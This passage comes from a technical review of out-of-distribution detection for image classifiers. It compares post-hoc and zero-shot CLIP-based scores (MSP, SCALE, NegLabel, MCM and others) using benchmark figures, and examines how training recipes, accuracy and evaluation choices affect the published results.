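| Mahalanobis++ | Means and covariance of normalised features | Normalisation and distances | None |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of every image | Search through stored features | k |
| ViM | Principal directions and α | Projection of the features | Number of directions |
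| ReAct | Clipping value b | Clipping and new logits | Percentile for b |
| ASH, SCALE | Nothing | Rescaling and new logits | Percentile |

The Mahalanobis scores also need the training labels to compute class means. Nearest neighbours, ViM and ReAct use the training images without labels.

ODIN depends most directly on OOD validation data. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They report that the choice of OOD images for tuning seems to matter little. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that this procedure produces a separate ε for each OOD dataset, and proposes a way to choose ε without OOD images. Lee and colleagues also used validation examples to learn the layer weights in the original multi-layer Mahalanobis method, but showed that ID images could suffice for tuning.

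The other settings have defaults or can come from ID data, but researchers often use OOD images to choose them. Krumpl and colleagues used a validation set of both ID and OOD images to tune every detector that needed tuning. Liu, Lochman and Zach compared values of γ and M on their OOD test sets, then checked GEN on SUN and Places, which they had not used before. A user without OOD examples cannot tune this way and has to rely on the published settings, whereas MSP has no settings to choose.

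## Do those scores beat maximum softmax probability?

Several of those scores beat maximum softmax probability on average at detecting new classes. In one of the widest comparisons, Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on the same ImageNet classes but with different training recipes. The eight OOD sets were the five from OpenOOD v1.5 listed earlier, handwritten digits, small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a collection of artificial images. For each network, they ranked the detectors by mean AUROC.

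SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15, and GRAM came second with 6.54. ASH, NNGuide and fDBD also did well. NNGuide combines nearest-neighbour distances with the logits, and fDBD measures how far an image's features lie from the decision boundaries. MSP was among the lower-ranked detectors, with or without temperature scaling.

SCALE's average rank of 5.15 means that about four other detectors typically beat it on a given network. The 95% confidence intervals of SCALE (4.08 to 6.22) and GRAM (5.84 to 7.24) overlap, so the order of the top two is uncertain. SCALE also benefited from the tuning on OOD examples described earlier, which MSP cannot use.

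AUROC depends more on how well a detector suits the network than on the detector itself. The choice of detector alone explained 7% of the variance in AUROC, while the combination of detector and network explained 21%. Without the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggle, the combination's share rose to about a third.

### The training recipe

Many detectors do best on the network researchers usually test them on. SCALE, ASH and ReAct had their best or nearly best results with the original ResNet-50 recipe. GRAM and fDBD were more consistent, with AUROC only about 2 points lower on average on the other networks. The table shows the mean AUROC over all 21 detectors for six of the 56 networks.

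| Training recipe | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 56.15% | 74.45% |
| Same procedure at strength zero | 75.90% | 88.90% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network, so at strength zero it is ordinary training. AugMix combines several altered versions of one image. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. TorchVision 2 uses MixUp and CutMix, along with stronger regularisation.

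The AugMix and MixUp networks are almost equally accurate, but their mean AUROC differs by 5.6 points. A likely reason is that MixUp trains the network to divide its confidence between two classes, whereas AugMix leaves the label unchanged. Krumpl and colleagues also found that MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 make feature vectors shorter and less varied between images. With TorchVision 2, the share of near-zero activations grows more than a hundredfold.

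These changes hurt scores that depend on strong activations. With iNaturalist plants as OOD images, the FPR95 of MaxLogit was 30.62% on the original network, 57.70% with MixUp, 70.93% with CutMix and 77.52% with TorchVision 2. The FPR95 of ReAct rose from 16.75% to 88.55% with TorchVision 2. The newer recipes change the activation pattern that ReAct's cap relies on.

Training with MixUp can put MSP ahead of scores that otherwise beat it. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROC over six OOD sets. With ordinary training, MSP reached 93.41%, MaxLogit 94.38% and Energy 94.53%. With MixUp, MSP fell to 87.82%, MaxLogit to 86.57% and Energy to 83.48%, although the classifier's accuracy rose from 95.45% to 95.81%.

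### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

Vaze and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks with higher accuracy on the known classes were also better at open-set recognition. Galil and colleagues found the same link across a wide range of pretrained networks, using MSP as the score. If the link held generally, developers could improve detection just by training a more accurate classifier.

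Krumpl and colleagues found that detection improves as accuracy rises, then gets worse. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The correlation was 0.38 for networks up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (76.19%) and −0.08 for networks above it. The correlation over all networks was 0.04, which doesn't show this pattern.

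Detection declines only weakly on average as accuracy rises above 76.19%, because the training recipes differ so much. AugMix improved both accuracy and detection, while TorchVision 2 had the highest accuracy of the 56 networks and one of the lowest mean AUROCs. The rise in detection at lower accuracies comes mostly from adversarially trained networks, so it may partly reflect adversarial training rather than accuracy.

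Part of the earlier finding probably follows from the use of MSP. As described in the first section, MSP separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but misclassified ones with only 67.70%. If those two figures stayed fixed, a classifier with 70% accuracy would have an overall AUROC of

0.7 × 90.72 + 0.3 × 67.70 = 83.8%,

and one with 80% accuracy would reach 86.1%. The AUROC rises by 2.3 points just because there are fewer misclassified ID images, even though the detector has not become any better at recognising new classes. The rise with accuracy was indeed steep for MSP and GEN, and only modest for nearest neighbours and fDBD.

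The fall in detection at high accuracy also depends on the score. It was pronounced for SCALE and ReAct but negligible for GEN and GRAM. Vaze and Galil had compared networks with different architectures and used only a few scores, so they could not isolate the effect of the training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues therefore kept the architecture fixed. In a smaller check on four vision transformers, higher accuracy again did not improve detection.

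Wang and colleagues, including Vaze, later reported a positive relation on small datasets and a negative one on large datasets. However, they compared only a few training methods, including Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier on examples of outliers. The negative relation on large datasets could therefore be specific to those methods. They also added three versions of the vision-language model CLIP to the comparison. The linear probe followed the trend, but zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP did not.

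Calibration does not reliably predict detection performance either. Across the 56 networks, the correlation between calibration error and mean AUROC was −0.17, and adversarially trained networks accounted for nearly all of that correlation.

### Near and far images on a standard network

Published leaderboards mostly report results for a ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues report ImageNet-1k results for nearly 40 methods and their combinations. SCALE appeared after the first version of that benchmark and is one of the strongest post-hoc scores on it. HyperAI's leaderboard *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood* lists SCALE with an AUROC of 81.36% and an FPR95 of 59.76%. The companion leaderboard, *Out Of Distribution Detection On Far Ood*, lists it with an AUROC of 96.53% and an FPR95 of 16.53%. Even with this leading score, a detector set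 to accept 95% of in-distribution images also accepts well over half of the near-OOD images.

The leaderboards have no entry for MSP, but other studies tested it on parts of the same benchmark. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 75.01% for MSP with a ResNet-50, compared with 75.05% for MaxLogit and 74.96% for Energy. On OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set, Yang and colleagues measured 84.0% for MSP, also with a ResNet-50. SCALE's lead over MSP appears to be several points on near-OOD images and more than ten on far-OOD images, but these figures are approximate because networks and test sets differ between the sources.

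The leaderboard figures also show SCALE at its best. They come from a classifier with 76.18% accuracy, almost exactly that of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and SCALE works particularly well with that recipe. Its results will probably be worse on a TorchVision 2 network.

### New classes in familiar-looking photographs

Most OOD sets differ from ImageNet in more than their classes. They come from other websites, show other kinds of scene, or contain more drawings, text and textures. A detector can score well by responding to these differences, even if it can't detect new classes. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to remove this shortcut. Its 31,807 images from 637 classes come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also supplied the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes, so both sets were collected the same way.

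Using the same source creates another problem, because the larger collection contains many classes that overlap with the known ones. The researchers took several steps to exclude them:

1. They removed the 1,000 known classes, all broader categories that contain them and all narrower categories within them. "Frozen dessert", for example, contains the known class "ice cream".
2. They removed all living things, because the category tree mixes biological ranks with everyday groups. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, a known class, but the tree does not connect the two.
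3. They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as unusual members of a known group, like the cat shown to a classifier for dogs and vehicles in the first section.
4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and another six hours removing mislabelled images. Pictures labelled "aqualung", for example, nearly all show a scuba diver, which is a known class.

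They then tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks, using the settings each method's developers recommended. Max-Cosine is the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and any class's weight vector. ASH-B is a version of ASH that sets all remaining activations to the same value. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score | OpenImage-O, new classes | ImageNet-OOD, new classes | ImageNet-OOD, failures |
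|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 55.0% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points, ViM by 4.3 and MaxLogit by 3.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM no longer beat MSP, and ASH-B fell slightly behind it. The paper reports MaxLogit's 0.7-point lead as the largest remaining improvement, but its own results show a 0.9-point lead for Max-Cosine. On a single ResNet-50, ODIN without its image alteration beat MSP by 1.2 points (80.4% against 79.2%).

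Wang and colleagues found similar results with other test images. Their new classes came from a benchmark that Vaze had designed to isolate semantic shift, with one part based on ImageNet and another on bird species. With a ResNet-50, the average AUROC was 80.68% for MSP, 80.74% for MaxLogit and 80.65% for Energy. For detecting changes in the appearance of known classes, the averages were 75.54%, 77.92% and 78.05%. MaxLogit and Energy, which use raw logits, were therefore better than MSP at detecting changes in appearance and about equal to it at detecting new classes.

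Nearest neighbours did better in tests by Krumpl and colleagues, with an overall AUROC of 87.93%, but their OOD images were easier. Only two of their eight sets were near-OOD, and the others included digits, clothing and artificial images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. They also tuned the number of neighbours for each network. Fixed settings may also explain ReAct's poor result, because a cap that suits one network can be far too low or too high for another.

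The nine scores tested on ImageNet-OOD did not include SCALE, which came out later. Its leaderboard result on near-OOD images suggests a real improvement. ImageNet-OOD also contains no living things, although many ImageNet-1k classes are animals. The results therefore apply to new objects and provide little evidence about whether a score can detect species outside those classes.

### Scores that react to the look of an image

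Yang and colleagues tested whether the newer scores respond too strongly to covariate shift by comparing ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 known classes. They used a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs, to measure each image's distance from the most similar ImageNet image. They then divided each set into 100 groups by this distance and measured how well a ResNet-50 separated each group from ordinary ImageNet images.

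More distant images were easier to detect. But after adjusting for distance, Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected renditions of known classes more easily than new classes, with a difference of about 9 points of AUROC for Energy. The difference was not statistically significant for MSP.

A photograph of an ostrich, a known class, shows the effect. The classifier recognised the ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and Energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still gave the right label with 98% confidence. MSP still scored the zoomed image above 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but Energy scored it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%.

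A new-class detector should score a sketch of a known object higher than a photograph of an unknown one. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the known classes, all nine scores did worse than chance when averaged over the 13 networks. MSP did best, with an AUROC of 46.4%, compared with 41.0% for MaxLogit, 39.9% for Energy, 31.8% for ViM and 26.3% for nearest neighbours.

In practice, the detector also rejects images that the classifier labels correctly. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images, then counted how many correctly classified images it also rejected. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet images with added blur, noise and other corruptions.

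| Score | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-C (corrupted) | ImageNet-R (renditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| MaxLogit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

MSP, MaxLogit and Energy are nearly equal on ordinary ImageNet images, so they would score about the same on a benchmark that uses only those images as ID. On corrupted images, however, MaxLogit would reject 12 percentage points more of the correct predictions than MSP.

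The same researchers also tested detectors on five untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights. They computed seven scores for blurred, noisy, redrawn and new-class images, comparing each type with ordinary ImageNet images. An untrained network has not learned any classes, so it has no basis for separating the two groups of images, and the AUROC should be about 50%.

For ImageNet-OOD it was, but the detectors confidently flagged blurred images as OOD and rated noisy images and many renditions as more familiar than the ImageNet photographs. Two other architectures gave similar results, except for ViM on one of them. Simple image statistics such as sharpness and contrast evidently pass through even random layers and affect the scores. The experiment shows that a detector can separate two image sets without any information about their classes, but it does not show how much of a trained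 network's score comes from these statistics.

Yang and colleagues also looked at the images on which the newer scores and MSP disagreed most. ViM tended to flag images that resembled textures, and ASH-B tended to flag images containing text. Both kinds were more prominent in OpenImage-O than in ImageNet-OOD, which could explain why the two scores clearly beat MSP on OpenImage-O but not on ImageNet-OOD.

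### Where the gain of MaxLogit comes from

In failure detection, MSP beat all eight other scores on ImageNet-OOD. It also came first when the test images included OpenImage-O photographs, corrupted images, renditions or sketches. MaxLogit fell 2.8 points behind MSP on ImageNet-OOD, despite its small lead in new-class detection, because it ranks misclassified ID images higher, as mentioned in the first section. Yang and colleagues measured this effect by computing the AUROC separately for each pair of groups:

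| Groups compared | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID and OOD | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Misclassified ID and OOD | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correctly classified ID and misclassified ID | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

New-class detection combines the top two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. With an accuracy of about 77%, this gives

- MSP: 0.77 × 86.9 + 0.23 × 54.7 = 79.5%;
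- MaxLogit: 0.77 × 86.3 + 0.23 × 61.8 = 80.7%.

These are close to the measured averages of 79.8% and 80.5%. Compared with MSP, MaxLogit scores 0.6 points lower on correctly classified images and 7.1 points higher on misclassified ones, so its small overall lead comes entirely from the misclassified images. Failure detection combines the top and bottom rows, because the detector must now also flag misclassified ID images. MaxLogit is slightly worse than MSP in one of these rows and 8.7 points worse in the other.

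Krumpl's figures for nearest neighbours show a similar pattern. For correctly classified ID images, the AUROC against OOD images was 89.13%, slightly below MSP's. For misclassified ID images, it was 83.96%, about 16 points above MSP's.

Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the newer scores bring little practical benefit. The conclusion is convincing for safety, since a detector that gives misclassified images high scores lets more errors through. It is less convincing for someone who wants to collect images of new classes, because a detector that accepts a misclassified cat keeps a known class out of the images to be labeled. The scores also do more than find the classifier's mistakes. Krumpl and colleagues point out that with the original ResNet-50, all 21 detectors separated misclassified ID images from OOD images better than chance.

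### Benchmarks for failure detection

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues had already compared how well methods from several research fields detect failures. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how its predictions are ranked by confidence. Lower is better. To compute it, one accepts images one at a time, from most to least confident, and averages the error rates among the accepted images at each step. Suppose a classifier labels four images and gets only the third most confident one wrong. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is 0.146. If the wrong prediction had been the least confident, the AURC would have been 0.0625.

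Accuracy matters because some methods change the classifier. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a better AUROC for finding errors than a version of MSP that averages the softmax over 50 passes with randomly disabled neurons. But the averaged version made fewer classification errors, and its AURC was better on both datasets.

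The study used images of tissue samples, house numbers, everyday objects and animals photographed by camera traps. The test sets included ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and new classes. The table gives some of the results for a convolutional network, as AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Training data and test | MSP | MSP averaged over 50 passes | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
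| Camera traps, ordinary images | 62.3 | 52.6 | 90.2 |
| Camera traps, unfamiliar subtypes | 69.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 289 | 269 | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers as new classes | 429 | – | 421 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet as new classes | 321 | 318 | 270 |

MSP or its averaged version was best or close to best in every test without new classes. MaxLogit and the Mahalanobis score did better on new classes that looked very different from the known ones, but mostly lost this advantage when the new classes were similar. Jaeger and colleagues left misclassified ID images out of these tests, so MaxLogit could not benefit from ranking them higher. Its lead on TinyImageNet therefore reflects better separation of correct predictions from new classes, unlike its lead on ImageNet-OOD.

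The averaged version requires a network with dropout, the training technique that randomly disables neurons, so it does not work with every frozen model. It also takes 50 times as many passes. It beat plain MSP by a clear margin on camera-trap images, so the result that no method beats "the softmax baseline" depends partly on counting both versions as baselines.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. It considered only errors on familiar kinds of image, with no new classes. Several of the scores required special training, so the comparison went beyond post-hoc detectors. None of them consistently outperformed the softmax probability of the predicted class, and repeating most of the experiments with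 two other network architectures did not change this.

Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, were more accurate than a single network on all six datasets. On the retina images, the classification AUROC rose from 89.9% to 91.8%. But ensembles were not consistently better at separating their correct predictions from their errors. TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class, did well on some datasets but much worse than MSP on kidney cells and chest X-rays. The classes in those two datasets were less clearly separated in the network's features, which probably made the distances less informative.

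The ImageNet-OOD study and Krumpl's measurements on 56 networks also favour MSP for failure detection. In Krumpl's measurements, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of only 63.15% for finding errors among ID images, about 22 points below MSP. MSP can still miss many errors. When Bernhardt and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of the correct predictions, a very high share of the errors also passed on most of the medical datasets, whichever score they used.

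## Do later zero-shot scores beat maximum concept matching?

Most later zero-shot scores beat MCM on ImageNet-1k, some by a wide margin. They use information that MCM leaves out, such as parts of the image, words from a dictionary or earlier test images. The gains are less reliable with other lists of known classes, where a score that does well on ImageNet-1k can do much worse than MCM.

### Matching parts of an image

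MCM compares the class names with a single vector for the whole image. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, point out that this vector mixes everything in the picture. Most ImageNet photographs of stretchers also show people, for example, and if unlisted objects dominate a photograph, MCM may reject it despite the listed object. GL-MCM (global-local MCM) adds a score for the parts:

1. Compute MCM from the whole-image vector.
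2. Take the vectors of the individual image patches before CLIP pools them into one, and project each into the space it shares with text. CLIP-B/16 has a grid of 14 × 14 = 196 patches.
3. Apply the softmax over the class names to every patch, and keep the largest value over all patches and names.
4. Multiply this local score by a weight λ and add it to MCM.

Suppose there are 100 names and the temperature is 1. A photograph of a nursery has a similarity of 0.24 with "cradle", and the patch that shows the cradle has a similarity of 0.30. An unfamiliar photograph has a best match of 0.24, both as a whole and in its best patch. In each case, the similarity with every other name is 0.20. MCM gives both photographs 0.0104, while GL-MCM with λ = 0.5 gives the nursery 0.01592 and the unfamiliar photograph 0.01561.

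The weight determines how prominent a listed object has to be. Miyai and colleagues used 0.5 for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates. For MS-COCO and Pascal VOC, two collections of everyday scenes, they used 1 and selected known images that also contained at least one unlisted object. The table gives the average FPR95 with CLIP-B/16.

| Known classes | MCM | Patches alone | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
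| ImageNet-1k | 42.74% | 73.59% | 35.25% |
| MS-COCO | 73.96% | 65.30% | 62.21% |
| Pascal VOC | 38.88% | 48.72% | 31.12% |

Scoring by patches alone works badly on ImageNet-1k, probably because 196 patches and 1,000 class names give an unfamiliar image 196,000 chances of an accidental match. It wrongly accepted 92.39% of the texture images, and adding the patch score to MCM, as GL-MCM does, slightly lowered AUROC on textures. With CLIP's ResNet-50, GL-MCM did clearly better than MCM on textures but no longer helped on iNaturalist plants.

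GL-MCM needs no extra data, but it took 31.5 milliseconds per image in one test, compared with 19.4 for MCM. It also depends on the high temperature it uses for the patches. Lowering that temperature from 1 to 0.01 raised FPR95 on ImageNet-1k to 50.72%.

### Adding words for everything else

NegLabel gives the softmax an alternative to the known names. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* describes the procedure:

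1. Collect tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database of English.
2. Compute each word's similarity to every known class name in CLIP's text space. Rate the word by the similarity that only 5% of the names exceed, so that one odd class name cannot rule it out.
3. Keep the 10,000 words with the lowest ratings as negative labels.
4. For each image, add up exp(similarity/τ) over the known names to get A and over the negative labels to get B. The score is A/(A + B).

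The method splits the words into 100 groups, computes a score for each group and averages the scores. An accidental match between a known image and a negative label therefore distorts only one group's score.

Suppose the earlier classifier for birds, cats and cars has "woodland" as a negative label. A photograph of a tree has similarities of 0.22 with "bird", 0.20 with both "cat" and "car", and 0.29 with "woodland". At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax over the three known names gives "bird" 79%. Adding "woodland" to the softmax lowers the combined share of the three known names to 0.1%.

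Summing over the known names also solves the laptop problem described earlier. If a photograph matches both "laptop" and "notebook computer", both matches raise its score.

On the four usual OOD sets for ImageNet-1k, NegLabel reduced the average FPR95 from 43.93% for MCM to 25.40%. The gain was largest for iNaturalist plants (from 32.20% to 1.91%) and smaller for textures (from 58.50% to 43.56%). Using 10,000 random words as the alternative labels lowered the average to 34.69%, so about half of the improvement came from having many alternatives and the rest from choosing them well.

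The paper uses a simplified model to explain why the number of words matters. The model assumes that an image matches each negative label independently of the others. Suppose known images match 1% of the words on average and unfamiliar ones match 1.3%. With 1,000 words, the averages are 10 and 13 matches, and a threshold that accepts 95% of known images also accepts about 73% of unfamiliar ones. With 10,000 words, the averages are 100 and 130, and a threshold that still accepts 95% of known images accepts only about 11% of unfamiliar ones.

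Real words overlap in meaning, and the later ones on the list are closer to the known classes. FPR95 was 36.14% with 1,000 words, 25.40% with 10,000 and 31.67% with 50,000. The model also requires unfamiliar images to match the negative labels more often than known images do. If they match less often, adding words makes detection worse.

### Learning from the test images

NegLabel fixes its words before processing any images, while AdaNeg, which Zhang and Zhang proposed in 2024, adapts as it runs. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* that AdaNeg stores features of test images and builds new negative vectors from them. These vectors can fit the unfamiliar images that actually occur better than dictionary words do. The final score is a weighted sum of the AdaNeg and NegLabel scores.

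Hu and colleagues also replace the text vectors of the known classes. CLIP's text and image vectors tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. A class name's vector may therefore not represent the typical image of that class well.

Their argument starts from the best class vectors that one could learn from labelled images. They prove that each of these is a weighted sum of image vectors: images of the class pull it towards them, and images of other classes push it away. If part of a text vector points in a direction that no combination of image vectors can reach, it can't equal the best class vector. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between the two is at least

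2 × (1 − length of the reachable part).

If the reachable part has a length of 0.8, the squared distance is at least 0.4. However, this bound may be zero in practice. CLIP-B/16 vectors have 512 numbers, so 512 linearly independent image vectors are enough to reach every direction, and ImageNet has over a million training images. The theorem then guarantees no gap, although the text vectors may still be far from the best ones. The better evidence for the method is how well it works:

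1. Start with the text vectors of the known names and of NegLabel's 10,000 negative labels.
2. Compute the NegLabel score of each test image as it arrives. Treat a score of at least 0.95 as known and one of at most 0.05 as unfamiliar, and learn nothing from scores in between.
3. For a known image, adjust the known class vectors so that their predictions for it come closer to CLIP's original class probabilities. For an unfamiliar image, do the same with the negative vectors. The steps shrink as more images arrive.
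4. Score the image with the NegLabel formula and the adjusted vectors.

CLIP's weights do not change. Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that the adjustment converges, but it assumes that rescaling vectors to length 1 never moves them further apart. That is false for short vectors. For example, 0.1 and −0.1 become 1 and −1. The proof also doesn't address detection errors, only agreement with CLIP's predictions, which can be wrong.

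The average FPR95 on the four usual OOD sets was 12.79%, compared with 18.92% for AdaNeg combined with NegLabel. Without negative labels, the method's average was 30.48%, compared with 43.93% for MCM, so adjusting the known class vectors helps on its own.

An image's score now depends on the images that came before it. In the main experiments, known and unfamiliar images arrived in random order. FPR95 rose only to 13.28% when all known images came first and to 13.75% when all unfamiliar images came first. A user still has to collect a stream of test images, and a threshold chosen at the start may not suit the adjusted vectors later.

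Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce CoEvo in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*. During testing, CoEvo uses the test images to find new negative words and refines a set of image vectors at the same time. The authors report an AUROC 1.33% higher and an FPR95 45.98% lower than strong negative-label methods on ImageNet-1k. The FPR95 figure is presumably a relative reduction, since NegLabel's FPR95 on the usual four sets is only 25.40%.

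### Adding a trained classifier

COOkeD, by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, is not zero-shot because it includes trained classifiers. It averages the class probabilities from three classifiers: a standard network trained on the known classes, a linear probe on CLIP's image features, and zero-shot CLIP at its own temperature of 0.01. The score can be the largest averaged probability or the entropy of the averaged probabilities, −sum of p_k log p_k, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability.

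Disagreement between the classifiers is a warning sign. Suppose they give a tree these probabilities:

| Classifier | Bird | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Linear probe | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Average | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The largest average probability is 40%, although each classifier assigns at least 60% to its top class. Averaging the three top probabilities instead would give 77%, which would not reflect the disagreement between the classifiers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that averaging the top probabilities consistently performed worst, and that entropy worked better than the largest probability on far-OOD images.

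The comparison of COOkeD with zero-shot scores covers five lists of known classes. For four of them, the table gives AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images with CLIP-B/16. COOkeD also uses a ResNet-50.

| Known classes | MCM | GL-MCM | NegLabel | COOkeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, near | 68.90% | 71.03% | 73.15% | 76.28% |
| ImageNet-1k, far | 91.33% | 92.01% | 94.65% | 93.48% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 73.63% | 75.22% | 70.10% | 86.89% |
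| CIFAR-100, far | 79.10% | 83.35% | 66.77% | 90.59% |
| Satellite images, near | 71.85% | 73.98% | 65.85% | 92.54% |
| Satellite images, far | 86.81% | 91.30% | 98.49% | 99.28% |
| Textures, near | 61.84% | 61.87% | 55.03% | 79.40% |
| Textures, far | 86.91% | 86.97% | 90.67% | 97.86% |

COOkeD's large gains come where CLIP's class names work poorly, and they require labelled training images. On ImageNet-1k, MSP on an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.02% on near-OOD images, almost the same as COOkeD and better than NegLabel. COOkeD improves far-OOD detection (93.48% against 85.23%) and classification accuracy (79.76% against 76.18%), but SCALE, on the same kind of ResNet-50, beats COOkeD on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

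The combination is also not always better than its parts. With a ResNet-18 and the largest average probability as the score, COOkeD had an AUROC of 94.30% on unlisted land types in satellite images, while the linear probe alone had 96.32%. COOkeD also must run two image networks for every test image.

### How large is the lead on ImageNet-1k?

Hu and colleagues compared the zero-shot methods on the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of OpenOOD.

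| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.11% | 84.77% | 79.02% | 68.54% |
| NegLabel | 75.18% | 94.85% | 69.45% | 23.73% |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 76.70% | 96.43% | 67.51% | 17.31% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 85.80% | 97.67% | 52.86% | 13.22% |

The new method also has a higher AUROC than SCALE on the leaderboards for both groups, and it uses no labelled training images. But it still accepts more than half of the near-OOD images at the 95% setting.

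MCM's results in this table are much worse than elsewhere. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got AUROCs about 9 points higher for near-OOD images and 7 points higher for far-OOD images, with the same size of CLIP model and the same OOD sets. The table below shows the AUROC from three studies, averaged over all five OOD sets.

| Study | MCM | NegLabel | NegLabel's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 74.9% | 87.0% | 12.1 points |
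| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 points |
| De la Jara and colleagues | 81.9% | 85.9% | 4.0 points |

The three studies report similar results for NegLabel, so most of the difference in its lead comes from their results for MCM. Hu and colleagues' MCM results are also hard to reconcile with one another. In their experiment on the four older sets, MCM accepted 32.20% of the iNaturalist images and 58.50% of the textures. The far-OOD group consists of these two sets and OpenImage-O, so even if MCM had accepted every OpenImage-O image, the group's average would be only 63.6%, below the reported 68.54%. The two experiments must therefore have used different settings for MCM or noticeably different images.

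Several choices affect published MCM figures:

- **Test images.** De la Jara and colleagues' implementation has an FPR95 of 42.7% on the four older sets but about 60% on the five OpenOOD sets. It accepts 88.7% of SSB-hard and 79.9% of NINCO, the two near-OOD sets.
- **Temperature.** In the same study, lowering the temperature to 0.01 reduced the average AUROC on the OpenOOD sets from 81.9% to 78.1%. That is still above the 74.9% in the first row of the table, so temperature alone probably doesn't explain it.
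- **Prompts.** NegLabel and Hu and colleagues' method use "the nice ⟨name⟩", while De la Jara and colleagues use "a photo of a ⟨name⟩" for MCM. Changes to the class names themselves matter too, as described earlier.
- **Checkpoint.** With CLIP-L/14 in place of CLIP-B/16, MCM's near-OOD AUROC in Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' tests rose to 73.28%. The far-OOD result hardly changed.

A new method's gain over MCM is informative only if the same study tested both methods on the same images, with the same prompts and checkpoint, and ran MCM at its intended temperature.

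### Rankings on other known classes

The audit of 17 sets of known classes by De la Jara and colleagues shows how the ranking changes outside ImageNet. These are some of its average FPR95 results with CLIP-B/16.

| Known classes | MaxLogit | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 75% | 61% | 51% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2% | 23% | 47% | 2% | 2% |
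| Pascal VOC | 58% | 52% | 38% | 27% | 20% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61% | 98% | 88% | 0% | 38% |
| Sketches | 97% | 88% | 83% | 56% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 18% | 18% | 17% | 36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 83% | 68% | 39% | 89% |
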